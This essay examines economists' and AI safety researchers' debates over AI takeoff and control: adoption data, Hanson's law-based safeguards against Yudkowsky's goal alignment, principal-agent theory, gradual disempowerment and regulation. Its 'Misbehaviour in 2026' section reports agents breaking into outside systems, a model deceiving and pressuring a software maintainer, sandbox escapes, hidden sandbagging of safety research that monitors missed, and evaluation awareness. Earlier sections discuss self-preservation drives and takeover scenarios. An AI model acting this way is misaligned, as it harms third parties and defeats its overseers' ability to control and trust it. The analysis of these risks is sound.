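The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share that had used AI in the previous two weeks rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. It has since reached 25%, and 28.2% of firms expect to be using AI within six months, according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Goldman Sachs report. Large firms are much more likely to use AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates recent averages of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% for those with fewer than five. He explains that older figures look so low because the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, whereas it now asks about any business function.

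Other measures of AI use are much higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that around the end of 2025, the 18% of firms that used AI had 32% of all employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work by November 2025. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of the McKinsey respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, so they don't represent ordinary firms. The Census figure is the best guide to how many firms use AI, but it counts a bakery that wrote one advertisement with ChatGPT the same as a bank that has rebuilt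 a department around AI.

AI has so far changed little for most companies that use it. McKinsey's own report on that survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), puts the share of companies that saw any effect on operating profit at 37%. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about the past three years. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms, although 69% of the firms used AI. Executives who used it themselves did so for an hour or two a week. The surveyed executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years, a little under 0.5% a year. That is six or seven times Acemoglu's estimate but still far too slow for a takeoff.

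The clearest effect on jobs is among young workers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. The group's 2025 estimate was 13%. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports the 19% figure alongside Goldman's finding that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the industry-wide rate.

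AI may not be the whole cause. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found a similar fall in early-career employment but no strong link to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Wages in the exposed industries had not fallen. Firms might still be hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to reduce the need for them, in which case employment would fall before the firms adopted AI.

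Layoffs are weaker evidence of AI's effect on the economy. Goldman counts 208,000 that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, with only 1,200 in the final month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. Companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the wave later, after another year of little hiring or firing.

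Building AI has so far affected the economy more than using it has. Construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, up from 212,000 in early June. Many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished. AI-related companies will invest more than $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to roughly 2% of national output. Some of this money is spent on imported chips, which add to American investment but not to American production.

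AI revenue is growing fast from a small base. If Anthropic and OpenAI together reach the $200 billion a year that Wiblin expected, that will be less than 0.2% of world output. Six more doublings would take it past 10%. Revenue also understates the benefit, since customers presumably gain more than they pay. But by the weak-link argument, a product that becomes very cheap and plentiful can end up as a small share of spending.

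None of this is yet visible in overall growth. American output grew by about 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1%. Jones and Tonetti's fast forecast starts from 4.2% growth in income per person, so the United States was not on that path.

### Electricity and computers

Earlier technologies also took decades to raise productivity. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. Productivity surged only in the 1920s, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. AI Frontiers estimates that electricity took forty years to absorb and computers took twenty. Computers had been in offices for decades before they helped raise American productivity growth in the late 1990s, by about 0.65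 percentage points a year on one estimate that the Forecasting Research Institute cites.

AI is spreading faster than either. The Goldman Sachs economists whose 2023 forecast Cunningham collected noted that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology. The Census figure has been rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029, seven years after the release of ChatGPT. The comparison favors AI, because a firm can try a chatbot in an afternoon but had to buy electric motors to try them. Firms in 2026 may have changed how they work as little as factories did when they first replaced the steam engine with a single big motor.

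The precedents are weaker for AI that can do whole jobs. Such AI might do much of the work of its own adoption, which electric motors could not. For example, it might write the software that connects it to a firm's records or prepare the documents a regulator wants. New firms might also start with AI staff and have nothing to reorganise. But somebody still has to accept responsibility when the work goes wrong, and a better model does not change a hospital's liability rules. In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but warned that predictions of explosive growth were about later years.

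### Why slow diffusion does not settle the debate

Hanson, an economist, expected fairly ordinary growth while machines are too expensive or too limited to replace workers, and then an economy that doubles in weeks or months. He never forecast gradual growth through the transition, so 2.4% growth is not a clear point in his favor. He allowed buyers and regulators months or years to adjust, not decades. His view differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's much more than the shared label "economic" suggests.

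Yudkowsky also expected ordinary growth at this stage, but for a different reason. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he doubted that AI would have time to transform most industries before one system became powerful enough to decide everything, partly because regulation keeps new technology out of large sectors such as housing and medicine. A laboratory system that is very good at research might add almost nothing to output, and it could become powerful before firms adopted it. Christiano's gradual takeoff is easier to check against economic data than either of the other two forecasts, because he defined it by the growth of world output.

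The weak-link argument can even make Yudkowsky's scenario easier to imagine. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the same dependence that delays AI's benefits may make its dangers arrive sooner. Nearly all of an economy's links must improve before it grows much faster, but damage to one link can harm the whole economy. AI that is superhuman only at software might add 1% to output and still help an attacker break into the financial system.

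Growth figures can test Hanson's view of the transition only once machines can do nearly every job for less than a person costs. If that happens and the world economy is still growing by 3% a year a decade later, he was wrong, and the economists who stressed institutions were right.

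## Control: laws and trade, or the goals of a single system

Hanson and Yudkowsky gave different advice about control because they expected different takeoffs. Hanson expected many AIs of similar power to share an economy. Each would have reason to fear the others, so courts, contracts and property rights might restrain them much as they restrain people. Yudkowsky expected one system to become far more powerful than everyone else. No court could punish it, so people would be safe only if it already had the right goals. Each man's advice would offer little protection if the other's forecast were right.

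### Hanson's preference for law

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argued that people should want robots as capable, law-abiding partners, for the same reasons they would choose a country if they had to emigrate: low prices, a market for their skills and little danger of robbery or murder. They would not look for a country whose inhabitants were sickly and stupid, or choose one by reading surveys of national values. Hanson was disagreeing with both his students and a group of experts. In October 2009, most of his law and economics students told him they wanted future robots to be weak, short-lived, easily killed and lower in status than people. The weekend before, some two dozen experts at a workshop had mostly agreed that the important thing was to give robots the right values.

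Hanson argued that people and robots can trade as long as robots are not vastly more capable, and that it hardly matters what robots want if they get it by trading. Later, he expected, people would have few skills worth buying and would be like pensioners choosing where to retire. They would need robots to respect their property, but in such a rich economy even a modest "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life. As a safeguard, he wanted robots to use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, so that they could not easily stop applying it to people.

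Hanson developed this argument in April 2010 in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that powerful AI with the wrong values would lead to disaster. Hanson thought the fear of robots resembled the fear of foreigners. He attributed it partly to an old instinct against strangers and partly to the fear that richer newcomers will outbid everyone else for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, a problem that gets worse if the newcomers have the *same* tastes. He took war and theft more seriously, but he thought nations had reduced both through commitments and monitoring, without needing to share each other's values. He recommended that people and robots live among each other under common institutions, so that many alliances would include both.

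*Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* applies this to uploads, another name for ems. Hanson warned against imposing special taxes on them, banishing them or treating them as property. He also conceded that everyone else could always agree to rob or kill a small group, as workers could do to retirees today.

In the 2008 debate that he and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep changing, as they had under farming and industry, and did not expect to decide what his descendants would value. He doubted that future societies would honour a claim by a few ancient humans to most of the world's income, but he thought they would enforce limited rights, for example to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves.

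### Whether selfish machines would keep the law

Yudkowsky doubted that law would work even with many AIs. He argued that human economies depend on people not being wholly selfish, and that an economy of wholly selfish agents would collapse or spend vastly more on policing itself. Hanson answered in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (December 2008) that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be affordable. He added that AIs might even reveal parts of their minds to prove they meant to keep a promise. One reader doubted that people could rely on "legacy property rights" for their survival, and thought the assumption sounded like science fiction.

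Another post, *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, explains that such rights depend on a very strong majority committing itself to punishing anyone who preys on the weak. The arrangement lasts until those who hold most of the power in society favour dropping it, whether or not they are most of the people. People are probably safe if institutions are stable for reasons that apply to any rational agents. But if that stability depends on human sympathy or a liking for conformity, replacing the powerful humans with machines might remove it. Nobody has separated these causes, because every legal system so far has involved only humans.

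Readers of *Prefer Law To Values* raised two further problems. One pointed out that a robot built to obey the law already has a value its designers gave it, so they might as well give it others. This seems right, and it brings Hanson's proposal closer to Yudkowsky's than the title suggests. Another worried about a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a single agent or coalition able to decide what happens in the world as a whole. A singleton would have no rivals to enforce the law against it.

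Law is also second best, even when it works. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares benefiting from trade with a vast economy to living in one whose "most heartfelt wish" is to please people. The second would be far better if anyone knew how to create it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Simon used comparative advantage to argue that people would keep working beside better machines. The principle is correct, but it promises less than people often suppose. Suppose that an AI and a person can each spend an hour on designs or on inspections:

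| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each inspection it does, while the person gives up only one. The person and the AI's owner both gain if they trade at five designs per inspection. The person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one, and the owner gets an inspection for five designs instead of ten.

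The example also sets a ceiling on the person's pay. The owner won't pay more for an inspection than it costs to have the AI do it, which is a tenth of an AI-hour. If an AI-hour rents for $100, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If firms build more AIs until the rent falls to $5, the ceiling falls to 50 cents. Designs get cheaper too, so the person can still buy as many. But food and housing need land and energy, and AI firms may bid for both. If the person needs $3 an hour to live, they are still better off trading, but they cannot survive on the wage. Hanson mentions in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that most horses ended up in this position, which is why his plan relies on savings.

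The principle also doesn't explain why the stronger side would trade at all. Suppose a person owns land worth 100 to the AI, future trade with the person is worth 5, and seizing the land would cost 10. Seizing the land is then worth 90, so a purely selfish AI would trade only if it expected a penalty of at least 85 for seizing it. A court that catches half of all thieves would have to impose a penalty of at least 170. If nobody can impose a penalty, the gains from trade still exist but don't protect the owner.

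### Yudkowsky's preference for the right goals

Yudkowsky expected no penalty on that scale, because he expected one project to get far ahead. His solution was *Friendly AI*, meaning AI whose goals remain good for people however powerful it becomes. In the 2008 debate he predicted that otherwise researchers with shallow insight would build a system that improved itself haphazardly, and that its goals might drift as it did so. Eventually it would learn to change itself reliably, and from then on it would preserve whatever goals it had. Wiener had asked people to check the purpose they put into a machine, but the machines he had in mind could not rewrite that purpose afterwards.

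The alternative was a design that would provably keep its goals through a billion rounds of self-modification. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would endorse if people thought about it long enough, rather than have programmers write in their favourite political ideals. Nobody has come close to meeting that specification. Hanson also saw a danger in the belief that the winner takes everything, because a group that treats technological competition as total war gives its competitors good reason to do the same.

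Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, used economics to argue that even a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he claimed that systems able to improve themselves would converge on the rational agent of John von Neumann's microeconomics. Such an agent gives every outcome a numerical value, its *utility*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. By contrast, a system with circular preferences, which prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, would keep paying for taxis that bring it back to where it started. A system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove preferences that waste its resources like this.

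*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) derives four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. It describes them as tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Suppose a chess program expects 100 units of utility from its future games and none if somebody switches it off. If there is a 10% chance of being switched off, preventing that is worth up to 10 units to the program, even though no programmer gave it a wish to survive. More computers would also help it win, even if they belonged to someone else.

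Hanson and Omohundro reasoned about the same selfish, rational agent. Hanson expected it to trade because he placed it among others strong enough to punish theft. Omohundro left out any such punishment, so he expected the agent to steal. He did not show that real AI systems would become such agents, and language models trained on human writing are often inconsistent. His argument applies better to a system that developers have trained heavily to complete a task.

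Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the thesis of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. The reviewer expected the book to explain how scaled-up versions of present systems would become so dangerous, and complains that it does not argue for its thesis properly.

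### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned the assumption that superintelligence has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a world of AI services, each doing a limited job with limited resources. One might translate documents, while another designs circuits or tests a design for faults. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including the research that produces better services. Recursive self-improvement would then happen across an industry, with people choosing between products at many points.

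In Drexler's view, a service that designs a factory has no goal that depends on whether it still exists next year. Separate services can also check each other's work, provided they do not have the same faults. Like Yudkowsky, Drexler expected superhuman ability, but he rejected the idea that a single mind would have it.

Companies have only partly followed him. They break work into separate tasks and use several AI systems to check one another. But the same general model now writes code, proves theorems and answers letters, and customers pay for agents that can work for days without asking for instructions. A design made of narrow services may be safer, but a firm that sells one loses business if a competitor's less restricted product needs less supervision.

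### The principal-agent dispute

Economists have a theory about supervising someone whose interests differ from one's own. A *principal*, such as an employer, delegates work to an *agent* whose efforts the principal cannot fully observe. The agent may do less work or keep some of the value for itself. Its extra gain from doing so is called an *agency rent*.

The theory became relevant to AI in March 2019, when Christiano published *What failure looks like*. He thought catastrophe was unlikely to begin with one malicious system taking everyone by surprise. In his first scenario, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, and these measures gradually diverge from what people care about. In the second, training also produces systems that seek influence, because such systems do well on many tests.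 They behave well as long as doing so benefits them. Eventually some shock makes many of them fail together, and people can't recover control.

Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this conflicted with what economists knew about agents. People who delegate twice as much valuable work should expect to lose roughly twice as much to imperfect agents, but they still come out ahead. Economists had identified many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and noisy results, but had not found that smarter agents are worse. In most of their models, agents are perfectly rational and earn only modest rents. Hanson doubted that a twelve-year-old king who needs someone to run his kingdom would do better with stupid ministers.

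Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied with real examples of child kings in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, aged ten, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in countries where courts punish gross betrayal, so their results can't show what happens when an agent is stronger than the courts. As one commenter noted, a list of deposed children is weak evidence about cleverness. It would be more useful to compare how often child and adult rulers lost their thrones.

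Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* by consulting the people involved and several economists. Christiano told them that his scenario did not need unusually large rents, because ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich and give people a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict.

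Even small rents could eventually leave people without control of most of the world's wealth. Suppose AI systems control 1% of all wealth and people control the other 99%. Human wealth grows by 5% a year, while the AI systems spend almost nothing and their wealth grows by 10%. The two shares become equal after about 99 years, when people are about 124 times richer than at the start. People then control only half of the world's wealth, though there has been no agency failure that an economist would call catastrophic.

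In Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, the disaster happens while the agent is doing the job. Carlier and Davidson found little about this in economic models, because the models almost always assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett gave them the example of a principal who pays for lower carbon dioxide levels, thinking only of carbon capture, when a chemical reaction that kills everyone would also lower them. He said such a model is easy to write, but economists rarely bother because the conclusion is immediate. Carlier and Davidson also found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent.

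Hanson was unimpressed. He replied to Carlier and Davidson in the comments that anybody can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that real employers are also unaware of a great deal. He added that he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different. He has a point there, but the literature he had described as large and robust has only two papers on weaker principals, so it gives his case little support.

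Other researchers have found the theory useful for a narrower purpose. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that no contract covers every situation. Human employees fill the gaps with law, custom and common sense, but an AI that follows only its written objective can't. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists had already defined several forms of *scheming*, in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own. These proposals combine some of each camp's thinking, because they still need engineers to build a system that understands unwritten rules and society to supply good ones.

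### Losing control through markets

*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how Hanson's plan could fail even if every contract is honoured. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions lose much of their reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI system rebels or breaks a law.

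Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it. A firm that keeps human managers loses to one with faster AI managers. A ministry that earns most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from an unhappy public. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others, since people with little income have less political influence to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose their influence this way.

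Their argument seriously challenges Hanson's comparison with retirement. Retired people keep their homes and pensions without working, but they also vote, have children who work, and are supported by workers who expect to grow old themselves. Machines would have none of these reasons to protect human pensioners. However, people would start out owning the AI and holding every vote and every seat in government, and they could notice the trend and tax or restrict it. The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Because people still do most of the world's work, the record so far provides little evidence about it.

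Christiano worried that people would notice trouble too late. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. After that, he said, "the ship has sailed", because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose going back. This is a reason not to wait for trouble before acting, but it assumes that the AI workers have interests of their own and act on them together.

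In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that such arguments treat AI as something like a separate species instead of a tool. Many economists have also been calm about AI. One reader, commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, attributes this to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so, rather than to anything economics teaches. Some economists are now less calm. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), sixteen Nobel laureates joined a July statement calling for urgent preparation for a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

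### Misbehaviour in 2026

Both sides could test their views against the incidents of 2026. That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that the agents knew this was outside their task, and that they sometimes expressed ethical hesitation but very rarely stopped because of it. Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, quotes one agent's written reasoning, which ended "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

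During a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute had run the test with internet access on and some of the model's safeguards off. It reported in October that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

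Anthropic also reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, an older and smaller model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to discover and report the incident.

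These cases support Yudkowsky's claim, once thought far-fetched, that a model can know what its designers want, state it correctly, and do something else while pursuing a task. They fit Omohundro's argument less well. The agents mostly took harmful shortcuts to finish an assigned job, which is quite different from gathering resources to take over the world. Anthropic described some of its incidents as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". People also discovered the behaviour and stopped it, which they could not have done with a system that had surpassed everyone.

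This is only partly reassuring, given METR's October review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will not hold if the models keep improving. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

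The evidence for Hanson's claim about clever agents is mixed at best. In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap. Economists are familiar with employees who hide a lack of effort, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this case. The drop was associated with ethical doubts that the model expressed about the work, and OpenAI thought the model would often have been right to refuse openly.

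Anthropic's models moved the other way. In a deliberately weakened *sandbox* (an environment meant to contain the model), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the later Mythos 5.2. So a more capable agent does not necessarily behave worse. But the UK institute found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which may partly explain its good behaviour. The institute also reported in December that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor and so, in agency theory, lets them extract larger rents.

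### Pauses, auditors and laws

If Hanson is right, companies and governments should respond to failures like these before they become disasters. They have responded fairly quickly. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains them without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

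Outsiders also gained some power to check AI developers. Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the same access as employees. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors and can delay their publications. In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York will require these reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits starting in 2028.

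Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, stated the principle in October in terms economists would accept. He said a company should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or become compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its May rate. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or about $1.4 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. Reuters reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the tests in question.

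These rules bind the companies rather than the AI systems themselves. Hanson wanted machines to live under the same law as people and to have a stake in it. Current law instead treats a model as a product and holds its developer responsible. That is probably right for now, since a model owns nothing a court could take, but it works only while the developer can control the model.

Carlier and Davidson suggested that if people could not enforce agreements with AI, they would promptly notice and stop using it. One reader doubted this at the time, and the events of 2026 support that doubt. Developers changed their tests and safeguards after the incidents, but they and their customers kept using the models. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and the researcher who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports left soon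 afterwards. Competition gives each company much more reason to fix faults that customers can see than to accept a long delay over a danger that nobody has yet experienced.

Correcting an AI system after release also depends on noticing its failures. Caplan, although he sides with Hanson on takeoff, agreed in a point-by-point reply on Econlib (2016) that an AI with hostile goals would probably appear friendly until it was nearly sure of winning. Learning from small failures may therefore not prepare an economy for a system that avoids them on purpose.

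### Acemoglu and Gans

Two economists argued about the incidents in October 2026. Acemoglu saw no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape human control. He blamed the incidents on what he called *distorted intelligence*. Developers train a general model on one narrow measure after another, such as finished tasks or user approval, and each round adjusts the whole model. He suspected that this makes the model better at the measured task and less reliable elsewhere, although he admitted that nobody can be sure. He recommended simpler measures that are harder to cheat on, and models that work only in clearly defined fields. His proposal resembles Drexler's services, but he reached it because he expected less from AI than Drexler did.

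He also asked whose objectives an "aligned" system would serve, since the leaders of AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. Neither Hanson's contracts nor Yudkowsky's guarantees fully resolve this, because a perfectly obedient AI could still serve very few people.

The economist Joshua Gans collected his replies to Acemoglu in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He agreed that somebody always chooses what a model learns to pursue. But he thought Acemoglu had described the old worry of AI safety researchers, in which a system is superintelligent *and* distorted, rather than an alternative to it. He objected more strongly to the remedy of confining AI to safe fields. He argued that this would have prevented most present uses and would leave experiments to a privileged few. Gans preferred to deal with harms as they emerge, and was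 optimistic because societies "have learned to live with and manage people with all their distortions".

Two years earlier, Gans (2024) had given this view a formal basis in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, which examined the case for delaying AI until regulators understand its dangers. If regulators can learn only by watching people use AI, delay also postpones the learning, and this generally favours faster adoption. Gans was more cautious in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he accepted that harms from AI may be hard to reverse and called for small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

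Gans's comparison with people is the weakest part of his case. Societies can manage dishonest people because no person is much stronger than everyone else, and because people can't copy themselves or work a thousand times faster than the police. If AI systems stay within similar limits, or if many of them restrain each other, his approach should work. It also depends on finding problems quickly. Anthropic needed two months to find and report the false police tip. If research ran at ten times its old pace, a developer would make what used to be twenty months of progress in that time, and its newest models would be that far ahead of the one it was investigating.
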